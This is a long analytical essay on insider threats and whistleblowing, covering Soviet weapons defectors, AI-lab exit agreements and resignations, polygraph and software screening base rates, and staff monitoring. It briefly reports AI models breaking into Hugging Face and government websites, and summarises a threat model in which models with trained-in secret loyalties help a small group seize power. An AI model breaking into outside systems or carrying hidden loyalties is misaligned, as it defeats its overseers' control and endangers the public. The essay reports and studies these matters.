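Peer reporting gives everyone in a laboratory a way to harm a colleague. Someone willing to cut a hole in a co-worker's protective suit would presumably also be willing to file a false report about her. NSABB wanted procedures to guard against frivolous and retaliatory reports, and both 2009 reports called for confidentiality. A laboratory could respond to a report by giving the person reported other duties while it investigates, with no mark against her. But even a short suspension can do harm, because losing a project can seriously disrupt a graduate student's career, as a participant in NSABB's public meeting pointed out.

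Prejudice is harder to guard against because people who act on it may believe they are being vigilant. Innocent scientists can look suspicious, as Hatfill did, and foreign researchers are especially vulnerable to false suspicion. The National Research Council cites a study of about 170 Americans who committed espionage between 1947 and 2007. Of those who began spying in 1990 or later, 58 per cent had relatives or close friends abroad. A colleague might wrongly take this as a reason to report anyone who often phones family overseas. The recent group was so small that a single person made up 7 per cent of it in one of the study's breakdowns. The study also included only spies, so it doesn't show how likely someone with family abroad is to spy, and a great many scientists have family abroad.

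One answer is to train staff to report worrying behaviour, regardless of who the person is. Defending suicide bombing to colleagues is a reason for concern in an officer of any religion. A clear rule about conduct might have made Hasan's colleagues less afraid of seeming prejudiced, and it would give a quiet foreign postdoc some protection from gossip. The rule works less well when the behaviour is ambiguous. Working alone at night could be a warning sign, or the person could be running a 14-hour experiment.

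Several participants in NSABB's meeting worried that reporting requirements would damage the trust that a laboratory group depends on. Staff may stop confiding in colleagues for fear of losing access, just as they might avoid a doctor. They may also stop if they distrust the authorities that receive the reports. In a 2008 survey by the Federation of American Scientists and the FBI, mentioned by the National Research Council, scientists viewed the FBI less warmly than the general public did. Only about 13 per cent of the scientists approached replied, so their views may not be typical.

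Relations with the government may well have worsened since. Houghton and Allen (2026) reported for KFF Health News that the Trump administration had stepped up arrests and public condemnation of federal scientists who study viruses. In June 2026, for example, prosecutors charged an NIH researcher with bringing biological specimens into the country without proper documents. Scientists who see such cases as a campaign against their profession may hesitate to report a colleague's sloppy paperwork, or even a colleague's threats, if they think the FBI will get involved.

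Supporters of peer reporting reply that trust grows when staff see a report lead to help. Whether it does depends on the person in charge. The National Research Council acknowledges that most scientific managers rise through intellectual achievement, often with no training in management. Universities, where much of the research takes place, are less likely than federal or commercial laboratories to provide such training.

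A bad leader can make the system work against the staff. NSABB expected students and junior researchers to be reluctant to report their supervisors, and the National Research Council found that building a trusted system becomes much harder when managers are "part of the problem". A researcher who keeps complaining about unsafe experiments may also look disgruntled, which is one of the signs that colleagues learn to report.

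## The case for protecting staff who warn about their own organisation

People who prioritise protecting whistleblowers worry that the leaders who run these safeguards may themselves be the danger, or that a whole organisation may be doing something dangerous with everyone's approval.

Staff run the experiments and read the test results, so they often know about a danger before any regulator does. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, the New York Times reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule.

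In June 2024, 13 current and former staff of leading AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that the companies knew a great deal about their models' abilities and the weaknesses of their safeguards, but had only weak duties to share this information with governments and none to share it with anyone else. Outside critics therefore rely on people who have worked at the companies to learn it. For example, two non-profit watchdogs compiled "The OpenAI Files" partly from insiders' accounts (Nolan, 2025).

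The danger may also break no law. The signatories complained that ordinary whistleblower protection mainly covers illegal activity. An accountant who finds that her employer is faking its profits can cite the law it has broken, but an engineer who thinks a model is too dangerous to release may have no law to cite.

### The Soviet weapons programmes

The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972. Soon afterwards it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that posed as a civilian drug business while developing those weapons on a huge scale. The KGB vetted the scientists and stationed officers in the institutes to watch them, and this kept the secret well. Although tens of thousands of people worked in the programme, no senior scientist is known to have revealed it to the West in its first 15 years or so.

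Vladimir Pasechnik ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, and the authorities trusted him enough to send him to France on business in October 1989. He defected to Britain from there, giving up his career and his country. He told British intelligence that Soviet scientists had developed antibiotic-resistant plague and that the programme was much larger than Western governments had believed. A common estimate is that it was about ten times larger.

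George Bush and Margaret Thatcher now had something specific to raise with Mikhail Gorbachev, and pressed him in private. In January 1991 British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites, where their hosts hid or explained away much of what the visitors had come to see. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, helped organise the concealment.

Alibek had believed the Americans ran a similar programme. By his own account, he changed his mind after touring US sites that December. He left Biopreparat soon afterwards and moved to the United States with his family in 1992. He told American officials that the Soviet Union had prepared to produce smallpox and anthrax by the ton for use in war. He also passed on what colleagues had told him about a 1979 anthrax leak from a military plant in Sverdlovsk. The leak killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials had blamed the deaths on tainted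 meat.

Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist at the Moscow institute that developed nerve agents, spoke out while still living in Russia. He was part of the security system himself, since his job was to make sure that foreign spies could not detect the institute's work from traces in the surrounding air and water. In 1991 and 1992 he told the Moscow press that the institute had developed a new class of nerve agents, now known as Novichok, while the government was negotiating a treaty to ban chemical weapons. The institute dismissed him after his first article, and security officers arrested him after a later one. Prosecutors tried him behind closed doors for revealing state secrets but dropped the case in March 1994, after protests at home and abroad. He later emigrated.

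The three men did more to inform the world than to change Russia's conduct. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the biological programme had existed and ordered it to stop. Pasechnik's evidence had helped to bring this about, but the Soviet Union had also just collapsed. Visits by foreign experts ended in the mid-1990s, and Russia never opened its main military biological laboratories to them. Members of the 1993 chemical weapons treaty did not add the Novichok agents to its list until 2019, the year after attackers used one in Salisbury, England.

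Still, screening for loyalty could not have exposed these programmes, because the employer was the danger and the screening protected its secret. Under CISA's definition, all three men would count as insider threats. But their history also shows that such warnings are rare and come late. Alibek had spent about 17 years making the weapons he described. Pasechnik and Alibek had foreign governments eager to listen to them, and once the facts came out, the programme was plainly wrong because it broke a treaty. AI researchers, by contrast, usually warn about lawful work, and other experts dispute how dangerous it is.

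### OpenAI's exit agreements

An AI company can penalise staff financially for criticising it. These companies pay staff partly in equity, a stake in the company that employees earn over time, and the part already earned is called vested equity. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, revealed that OpenAI was asking departing staff to promise not to criticise it. According to her account, which Futurism quoted, the promise lasted for life, and even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

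Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned that April because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as AI approached human ability. He refused to sign, although he expected to lose about 85 per cent of his family's net worth by refusing. He still had to keep the company's secrets, but he was free to criticise it.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces his statement, in which he wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Gizmodo then reported that, according to documents leaked to Vox, Altman and other executives had signed papers containing the threat. He may not have read them closely, but the report made his explanation harder to accept.

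OpenAI soon dropped the policy. According to NBC Los Angeles, it told former staff in a memo that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. Quartz reported that it would also release them from the ban on criticism, unless the ban was mutual. Kokotajlo therefore seems to have lost nothing by refusing, but he could not have known that at the time, and a threat like this can silence people even if the company never carries it out.

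### The "Right to Warn" letter

Kokotajlo was one of the 13 people who signed the open letter a few weeks later. Eleven of them were current or former OpenAI staff, and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind. The four who still worked at OpenAI all signed anonymously. The group asked AI companies to make four commitments:

- not to ban criticism about risk, or punish it by interfering with anyone's vested equity
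- to provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation
- to let staff raise concerns openly, including in public, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed

The last request went furthest because it would protect people who reveal things they had promised to keep secret. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders, one of the signatories, distinguishes trade secrets from other confidential information. Trade secrets would help a rival copy the company's systems, while other information, such as internal discussions or details of safety systems, may give a rival no advantage. An employee could therefore publish a memo in which managers agreed to skip a safety test without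 revealing how the model works.

The signatories revealed few specific dangers. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* called their charges thin and suggested that the agreements they had signed might explain why. That may be right, but outsiders could not tell whether the signatories were withholding serious evidence or had none.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model. In posts on X, he wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

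He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not taken in how much was at stake. Anthropic's staff had, he wrote, but they believed they must win the race because any rival would be less careful (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises his complaint as being that the safety work was inadequate to the pressure the companies were under. He did not claim that either company's work was fake.

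Coxon revealed no secret document and accused nobody of breaking a rule. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, and he said he had not seen it compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. He feared that competition would force it to do so later. A law that protects only people who report wrongdoing would give him little protection.

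His warning carried more weight because people who still worked at Anthropic agreed with it. Evan Hubinger leads the company's research on alignment, which means getting AI to act as people intend. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more concerned.

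Within days Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI companies to slow down. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models on 25 September and then decided not to release its newest one. On 29 September the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump, who had called warnings about AI a "hoax" earlier that month. In Congress, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills.

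Coxon probably caused only part of this. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he changed his mind because AI had begun to advance much faster and because OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had already asked for tools to slow development. New reports of models breaking into outside systems, including government websites, appeared throughout September. The resignation drew public attention to a problem that already worried many insiders.

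Coxon's influence on one former colleague is easier to trace. Benton (2026) writes in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that he had left two weeks earlier and planned to explain his decision later, but that Coxon's resignation made him want to say more right away.

### Whether to quit or stay

Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped lay the foundations of modern AI, wanted many more people to follow Coxon. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he told AI researchers on 8 October that safety work at the companies was not slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicted with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He admitted that he had once played down the risks because he wanted to keep doing work he loved, and he suspected that some of his readers were doing the same. Coxon had told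 Time magazine that colleagues felt "almost resignation", accepting that the race was happening and trying to make their own small part of it safe.

Bengio accepts that there are real reasons to stay, above all that staff have far more information and resources than the public, which is also the main objection to his advice. If the most cautious researchers leave, the company may replace them with people who worry less, and fewer of those who remain will object to a dangerous plan. Hubinger and Marks had stayed, so they could back Coxon as current employees. Someone who leaves also stops seeing new results, and in AI, inside knowledge can lose its value within months.

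The effect of a resignation also depends on how many people resign together. A company can easily replace one researcher, but it might have to change course if a whole safety team threatened to leave. Safety staff who stay have some power only if managers believe that they might leave. Bengio isn't a neutral adviser, because he runs LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build safer AI, and his letter says that the organisation needs people like his readers.

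Benton took a middle course and announced he would join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI companies' systems. Evaluators can criticise a company without drawing a salary from it. But they see only what the company shows them, so they still need cautious people inside the company who know what to look for.

### Leaders who might use AI to seize power

Some researchers worry more about a few leaders deliberately misusing AI than about careless companies. In 2025 Tom Davidson and two colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation, argued that advanced AI could help a small group take control of a country. People who try to seize power have always needed many others to obey them, and a coup can fail because soldiers refuse to shoot or officials refuse to carry out orders. If AI systems could do their work, a leader would need far fewer people to agree.

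The Forethought researchers describe several ways this could happen. The head of a company or a government might build AI systems that openly obey only him. He might instead have a secret loyalty trained into models that an army or a ministry later adopts, believing they are neutral. Or a small group might keep the most powerful models to itself and use them for hacking, designing weapons and planning its strategy. The researchers do not accuse any current executive of attempting any of these.

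Staff might notice such a plan early. An engineer could find training data that rewards a model for favouring one person's interests, or discover that a secret project is using a lot of computing power. She could refuse to help and take the evidence to the board or an outside body. Staff could also ask in advance for rules that make such a plan harder to carry out. For example, the rules could require people from several teams to approve any change to whose instructions a model follows, and outside experts to test models for hidden loyalties.

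Staff become a weaker safeguard as AI takes over their work. Amodei writes that AI's growing ability to build its own successors is the main reason for the recent acceleration in AI development. An executive who could have AI agents retrain a model would need fewer engineers, so fewer people could report him or refuse to help. If the person seizing power already leads the government, the regulator an employee reports to might be part of the plot.

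### Mistakes, motives and dangerous details

Whistleblowers can be wrong. An engineer may see one alarming test result without knowing that a later test explained it. Even a well-informed insider may be making a prediction that nobody can check yet. Inspectors could look for the factories and test chambers that Pasechnik and Alibek described, but Coxon was warning about machines that did not exist. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* quotes several sceptics, including Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, who called the warning a "doom loop", and the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who said he knew of no realistic way that AI could kill everyone.

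Coxon's colleagues know the technology well, but they work together and read much of the same research, so their estimates are not independent and their support does not settle the matter. The fear does extend beyond the leading companies. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, which Nolan cites, the typical respondent put the chance of human extinction or something similarly severe at 5 per cent. These answers are still opinions, but they came from a wider group, years before Coxon resigned.

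Warnings can also serve someone's interests. Huamani notes that sceptics think AI companies talk about extinction to make their products seem all-powerful. That explanation fits Coxon poorly, because he left Anthropic two months before any of his equity there would have vested. He still held equity in OpenAI, but he criticised OpenAI too.

Todor Markov's motives are harder to separate from his employer's. Fortune (2025) reported that 12 former OpenAI employees supported Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company in an April 2025 court filing. One of them was Markov, who had since joined Anthropic, a rival. He called Altman "a person of low integrity" and accused him of lying to employees. Markov's job at a rival is a good reason to ask for documents before believing the accusation, though it does not make the accusation false.

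Alibek's later career also shows why insiders' stories need checking. He went into the biodefence business in the United States, and the Los Angeles Times reported in 2007 that he had profited from the fear of biological attack and that other scientists disputed some of his claims. But Pasechnik had independently described a vast secret programme, and Yeltsin had admitted that it existed, so the doubts apply mainly to claims that only Alibek made.

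A truthful warning can spread dangerous knowledge. Mirzayanov left the chemical formulas of the Novichok agents out of his early articles but published them in a memoir in 2008. He argued that governments would not control the agents while they stayed secret. A leaked cable shows that in 2009 the US State Department told its diplomats to avoid discussing the book. There is little reason to think the book helped the Salisbury attackers, because Britain blamed the attack on Russia, where Soviet chemists had invented the agents. A terrorist group with a good chemist might have found it more useful. AI staff face the same problem when the best proof that a model gives dangerous advice is the advice itself.

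### Disclosure in stages

Supporters reply that staff have options between silence and public disclosure. The "Right to Warn" signatories agreed that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. If a company had an adequate anonymous route to its board, regulators and independent experts, staff should use it first and go public only if it failed. Until the company created such a route, the signatories wanted staff to remain free to speak publicly.

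Under a staged system, the engineer who copied sixty files and wrote to a biologist would instead start by telling the board that the test results worried her, without copying anything. If the board did nothing, she would go to an outside body with the right experts and secure computers, which could demand the files from the company. If that body confirmed her fears, it could warn the public that the model was unsafe to release, without revealing how to alter a virus.

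Pasechnik and Alibek did something similar. They told intelligence services, and the details stayed out of the newspapers for years. But this let a few officials decide how hard to push Moscow. Western leaders wanted Gorbachev to stay in power, so they had reason not to embarrass him. A body that receives a warning may fail to act on it for reasons that have nothing to do with safety, so a staged system probably needs deadlines after which the employee can take the matter further.

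Anonymity is also hard to guarantee. If only 20 people can copy a model's weights, as RAND recommends, a detailed warning about how the company handles those copies must have come from someone in a very small group. The stages take time as well, and an employee who learns of a dangerous release the day before it happens can't wait a month for a board to meet.

Amodei's essay describes a commitment that could shorten the process. Anthropic has committed to giving a team of outside evaluators, from a group such as METR, continuing access much like an employee's. A worried researcher could then speak to someone in the building who was already allowed to see the evidence. Altman said he would match the commitment, but the following month OpenAI dismissed three staff over what they had allegedly shared with an outside testing group. Because the evaluators would be there at the company's invitation,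 they might also hesitate to publish a warning for fear of losing their access. Amodei wants governments to require other leading AI companies to admit such evaluators too, which would make it harder for a company to remove those who criticised it.

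## Can screening find a rare attacker?

Organisations screen employees to identify a dangerous person in advance, so that they can remove that person and leave everyone else alone. Even a good test does this badly when almost everyone who takes it is harmless.

### Why most flagged people are harmless

The usefulness of a screen depends on three numbers. Its sensitivity is the share of real threats that it flags. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless people that it flags by mistake. The base rate is the share of the screened group who really are threats. Bayes' theorem, a rule of probability, combines them:

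chance that a flagged person is a threat = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (false positive rate × (1 − base rate))]

When threats are rare, the harmless group is so large that even a small share of it outnumbers the threats.

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) illustrates this with a hypothetical group of 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies. All of them take a polygraph test, which records heart rate and other bodily responses during questioning. The example assumes an accuracy index of 0.90, meaning that a randomly chosen spy would look more deceptive than a randomly chosen loyal employee nine times out of ten. The council expected real polygraphs to be less accurate than this.

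The agency must still decide how suspicious a result must be to count as a failure. A sensitive setting catches eight of the 10 spies but also fails 1,598 loyal employees, so only about one in 200 of those who fail is a spy. A less sensitive setting fails only 39 loyal employees, but it catches two spies and misses eight, so about one in 20 of those who fail is a spy. This second setting classifies more than 99.5 per cent of employees correctly, but a test that passed everybody would score 99.9 per cent while catching no spies.

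Ten spies in 10,000 is probably far more than the share of laboratory staff who would attempt a mass killing. Nobody knows the real share, but the table also gives results for one attacker in 10,000. The fractions are averages, so 0.8 means an 80 per cent chance of catching the one attacker.

| Screen of 10,000 employees | Threats flagged | Harmless people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a threat |
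|---|---|---|---|
| 10 spies, sensitive setting | 8 | 1,598 | 1 in 200 |
| 10 spies, strict setting | 2 | 39 | 1 in 20 |
| 1 attacker, sensitive setting | 0.8 | 1,599 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 attacker, strict setting | 0.2 | 39 | 1 in 200 |
| 1 attacker, two independent sensitive tests | 0.64 | 256 | 1 in 400 |

In the last row, everyone who fails the first test takes a second one that is equally accurate and makes unrelated mistakes. The second test clears most of the harmless people but lowers the chance of catching the attacker from 80 to 64 per cent. A third such test would leave about 41 harmless people flagged, roughly as many as the strict polygraph, but would catch the attacker about half the time, compared with a fifth of the time for the polygraph.

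But real tests tend to be wrong about the same people. An anxious scientist may react strongly to a polygraph and come across badly in an interview, while a trained infiltrator may have prepared for both. An examiner who knows that someone has already failed one test may look for reasons to agree. If two tests flagged exactly the same people, the second would add nothing. Doctors can follow a suspicious mammogram with a biopsy, but the National Research Council knew of no more accurate test that could be used to follow up a polygraph in security screening.

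A test that is nearly useless for predicting an attack can still be useful for investigating one, because investigators usually test people whom they already suspect. The council considered a weaker polygraph, with an accuracy index of 0.80, set to catch half of the guilty. Someone who fails it has an 81 per cent chance of being guilty if half of the suspects are guilty, but a 0.4 per cent chance if one employee in 1,000 is.

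### What the FBI check's refusals show

By 2009 the FBI check had led to 192 refusals in 31,349 applications, or about 0.6 per cent, and refusals have stayed rare. The Federal Select Agent Program reports between 10 and 30 refusals a year from 2015 to 2023. In 2024 it refused 18 people and granted 4,210 approvals, including renewals, a refusal rate of about 0.4 per cent. None of the four people who appealed that year succeeded, whereas 22 of 58 appeals had succeeded by 2009.

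Seven of the 18 people refused were in the United States illegally, six had serious criminal convictions, three used illegal drugs, one was under indictment, and one met the mental health exclusion. None was refused for links to terrorism or a foreign power.

The low refusal rate, which reassured NSABB, does not show whether screening works. If one applicant in 10,000 were a future attacker, there would have been about three among the 31,349. A perfect check would have refused only those three, while a useless check that refused 192 people at random would most likely have missed them all, yet both refusal rates would have been below 1 per cent. The figures also leave out anyone who never applied for fear of failing.

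The absence of attacks is only slightly more informative. The programme says there have been no reports of members of the public falling ill or dying because of select agent work in regulated laboratories since the programme began in 2003. Suppose there would be one insider attack every 20 years on average without screening, and screening halves the risk. The chance of 20 years without an attack would be about 37 per cent without screening and 61 per cent with it, so the absence of attacks over that period would not be surprising either way.

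The FBI check can still be good at its narrower job of finding legally disqualifying facts, even if it cannot predict which scientist will turn violent.

### How accurate polygraphs are

Most polygraph research concerns specific events. In a typical laboratory experiment, some volunteers commit a mock crime and examiners try to tell who did it. Across 52 sets of laboratory results, the National Research Council found a median accuracy index of 0.86. It thought these results overstated the polygraph's accuracy in the field, partly because volunteers have little to lose. The volunteers also had no training in beating the test, which a spy might have.

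Security screening with a polygraph is harder because there is no known event to ask about. A question such as "Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?" may trouble an honest employee who once said too much at dinner. The council found only one field study that directly tested accuracy in screening job applicants, and it was flawed. The council concluded that polygraphs were not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on in screening employees.

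Later research has not settled the dispute. *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique*, a 2019 review, concluded that the quality of studies had changed little and that the council's main conclusions still stood. In 2021 Honts and two colleagues, one of whom worked for the lie-detection company Converus, combined 138 datasets on the most common forensic test and reached a more favourable view. They also found the test worked better when people were more motivated, which weakens the objection that laboratory volunteers have too little at stake.

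Even if Honts is right about forensic tests, the result does not carry over to screening. The psychologist Aldert Vrij argues this in *The Polygraph*, a podcast debate from CREST, a British security research centre. He complains that practitioners quote accuracy rates of 80 to 90 per cent from tests about specific events as if they applied to much vaguer questions.

In practice, agencies seem to set polygraph tests so that few people fail. The US Defense Department reported that 290 of 8,784 people, about 3 per cent, reacted significantly or disclosed something substantive in counterintelligence polygraphs. After the Robert Hanssen spy case, the FBI tested about 700 staff, and fewer than 1 per cent had results it could not resolve. The council thought that Hanssen would probably have passed such a test repeatedly.

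### Personality and integrity tests

Integrity tests are questionnaires that employers use to identify dishonest or unreliable workers. Some include direct questions about theft, such as whether the applicant has stolen and how common he thinks stealing is. Others measure traits such as dependability, thrill-seeking and hostility. In its 2009 report on select agents, the National Research Council cited several reviews showing that these tests can predict theft, absenteeism and poor job performance.

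Those are common problems, so researchers can check the predictions against what employees later do. The council found no research linking test scores to espionage or similar threats. Someone who would steal a laptop from a laboratory may well refuse to steal a pathogen, especially if he knows the buyer wants to kill people.

Clinical personality tests are designed to detect mental disorders. The best known, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, dates from the 1930s, and employers use it to assess police officers, pilots and nuclear plant workers. It may help identify people who are unfit for stressful work. A further problem with using it to find terrorists is that most of them do not seem to be mentally ill. Studies of imprisoned terrorists, cited by the council, found that mental illness was no more common among them than in the general population.

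Many terrorists belong to a group and act for a cause, so this evidence may not apply to a lone scientist such as Ivins, if the FBI was right about him. Still, the council found little evidence that any particular disorder makes bioterrorism more likely.

### Software that scores employees' behaviour

Software can monitor employees continuously, comparing their logins, messages and file transfers with what is normal. Recent AI models can also read the messages and look for connections between events.

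*OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) tested ten AI models on 51 days of records from a simulated company. One employee was disgruntled, one was stealing data and a third had carelessly exposed a password. All ten models identified the first two. But on records from before anyone had misbehaved, most models flagged one of 48 innocent employees, and Llama 3.3 70B, an older model from Meta, flagged 39.

One false alarm among 48 people is a rate of about 2 per cent. At that rate, software monitoring 10,000 people, one of them an attacker, would flag about 208 harmless people. Even if it also flagged the attacker, only about one in 209 flagged people would be the attacker. The true rate could be much lower or higher, because 48 people are too few to measure it well. Newer models may do better, but they would need to do far better to be useful.

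Eight of the ten models also wrongly classified a victim as an attacker. The data thief had phoned a colleague and then broken into his account, and these models counted the strange login as evidence against the colleague. The other two classified him as innocent because his normal activity had continued that day on his usual devices.

Flynt's main test required two suspicious signs before referring an employee for investigation. This reduces false alarms, but it missed the careless employee, who gave only one sign. A separate scan for exposed passwords could catch him. An insider who secretly makes a single copy might also give only one sign, and nobody can write a separate scan for every possible act.

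An earlier test shows that when threats are rare, most alerts can be false. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) gave two models 385 artificial log entries, four of which recorded threats. Both models caught all four, but GPT-4o also flagged 44.5 per cent of the harmless entries, so only 2.3 per cent of its alerts were correct. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrongly flagged just over 10 per cent of the harmless entries.

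Some published scores look much better. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) describes a system tested on CERT, a widely used set of company records. The system caught 81.4 per cent of the insiders, and 57.6 per cent of the people it flagged were insiders. It raised about six false alarms a day. The paper calls the records real, but Flynt describes them as synthetic. Malicious activity made up 1.26 per cent of the daily records, so it was far more common than a mass-casualty attack would be. If insiders were rarer, the same system would be wrong about a much larger share of the people it flagged.

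Live systems can do well against more common threats. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) reports that customers at 208 organisations graded 1,088 alerts from a Microsoft tool that looks for cyber intrusions, and judged about 80 per cent of them correct. Intruders leave technical traces, and the tool examines incidents already under investigation, where real attacks are much more common than attackers are among ordinary staff. The customers graded only some of the alerts, and their grades do not show how many attacks the tool missed.

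### What supporters of screening reply

Screening may prevent harm without identifying an attacker, so supporters can accept this arithmetic and still want to screen. Fingerprinting may deter a would-be infiltrator from applying to a laboratory, and an employee may admit to a security breach because he expects a polygraph to expose it. The National Research Council thought such effects likely, although it found hardly any research on what makes screening deter people.

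Deterrence depends on what people believe about the test, so even an inaccurate polygraph may deter some people. But the effect would weaken if everyone knew that almost nobody fails. Deterrence also does little to stop an employee who joins with no bad intent and later has a breakdown, or one who acts because a criminal has threatened their family. The test can also put off good applicants who fear a false accusation.

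The best evidence about admissions comes from people already convicted of crimes. Don Grubin, a forensic psychiatrist who debated Vrij on the CREST podcast, compared British probation areas that used polygraphs on sex offenders with areas that did not. Offenders in the polygraph areas made about five times as many new disclosures relevant to their supervision. Vrij accepted that polygraphs produce disclosures but said that they had no effect on reoffending, that good interviews can also produce disclosures, and that a clean result can give false reassurance. Serious misconduct is far more common among convicted offenders than among microbiologists.

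Another reply is that some screening is cheap. A search of police and immigration records costs little compared with a catastrophe, and refusing access to a fugitive does not require predicting what he might do next. This is a good defence of the FBI check, but it does not justify expensive or intrusive tests that try to guess people's intentions.

A flag can also prompt a closer look instead of a dismissal. In the example with one attacker, failing the sensitive polygraph raises a person's chance of being the attacker from one in 10,000 to one in 2,000. Ending a career on those odds would be unjust, but it might be reasonable to check the person's recent work or make sure for a while that she does not work alone. The National Research Council said that if agencies use polygraphs at all, a failed test should lead only to further investigation.

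A follow-up investigation helps only if there is something it can find. It may turn up missing samples or secret payments, but not an intention that someone has kept to himself. At the US Department of Energy, follow-up investigations almost always cleared people unless they had confessed during the test. The process can also do harm. At one time the CIA had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, and some officers were in effect suspended for years. Losing people this way is especially harmful in a small field, where an employer may be unable to replace a specialist.

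People can also read too much into a pass. In the same example, someone who passes still has about a one in 42,000 chance of being the attacker, which in practice is not much different from the one in 10,000 chance before the test. Yet the council met officials at several agencies who seemed to believe that passing cleared a person of suspicion. That belief invites the complacency the council's 2009 report warned of.

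### What data would settle the question

A test would need a very low false positive rate to justify treating a flagged person as a probable attacker. Suppose one employee in 10,000 is an attacker and the test catches 80 per cent of attackers. A flagged person would have at least an even chance of being an attacker only if the test wrongly flagged no more than one harmless person in 12,500. Researchers would have to test about 37,500 harmless people without a false alarm to show with 95 per cent confidence that the test meets this standard. That is more than four times the number of people approved to handle select agents in the United States.

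Measuring sensitivity would be even harder, because there are too few known attackers to test. Researchers could instead study more common misconduct, such as theft of materials or deliberate security breaches. They would score everyone at the start, hide the scores from managers and investigators, and record what people later did, including those who passed. This would show whether a tool adds anything to an ordinary background check. A tool that failed at this easier task would be hard to defend, though success would not prove that it can find a mass killer. Hiding a score would be difficult to justify if it revealed an immediate danger.

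Deterrence is easier to study. Agencies could introduce a check at different sites in a random order and compare the number of violations, admissions and resignations before and after. They would need to look for violations equally hard at every site, or the sites with more checks might find more violations even if no more occurred.

Agencies could also publish how many people each check flags, how many of those an investigation confirms as threats, and how many it clears. The National Research Council repeatedly asked the Department of Energy for its manual on weighing polygraph results against other evidence. Officials first said the manual was for official use only, and later that they had not finished writing it.

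## Do security rules silence people who warn of danger?

A screen that flags many harmless people will probably flag some who are trying to report a danger. Security officers commonly look for a grievance against management, contact with outsiders, unusual access to files and work at odd hours. The engineer who copied sixty files and wrote to a biologist would show several of these signs even if she only wanted to warn a regulator.

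Better software would not solve this problem, because whistleblowers and thieves behave alike. Suppose a company employs one thief and ten people who are quietly gathering evidence of a danger, and its monitoring catches 80 per cent of both groups. On average, it will flag ten whistleblowers for every thief, and raising the detection rate to 90 per cent will not change that ratio. The numbers are invented, but serious concerns are surely more common than attempts at catastrophe.

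The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) identified critics among its staff by monitoring their computers. Some of its scientists had complained that managers were approving medical devices despite safety problems. After confidential information about a manufacturer's device reached the press, the agency installed software on five scientists' computers to record what they typed and what was on their screens. Lichtblau and Shane reported in the New York Times (*Vast F.D.A. Effort Tracked E-Mails of Its Scientists*, 2012) that the operation collected more than 80,000 pages, including messages to members of Congress, lawyers and the federal office that handles whistleblowers' complaints.

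The FDA said it was looking for leaks of trade secrets, which it has a legal duty to protect. The health department's inspector general later agreed that the FDA had reason to suspect a leak, but criticised it for not first considering whether such extensive monitoring was appropriate. Even if the FDA did not want to punish critics, it learned from the monitoring who was complaining, to whom and about what.

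### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety staff

In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety, and the Wall Street Journal broke the story on 1 October. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of how its models broke into Hugging Face, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team.

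OpenAI first said that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. It then told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, with several violations. On 9 October it said publicly that a thorough investigation had found breaches of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). Chan (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, that the company also denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. The company did not identify the information or the policies.

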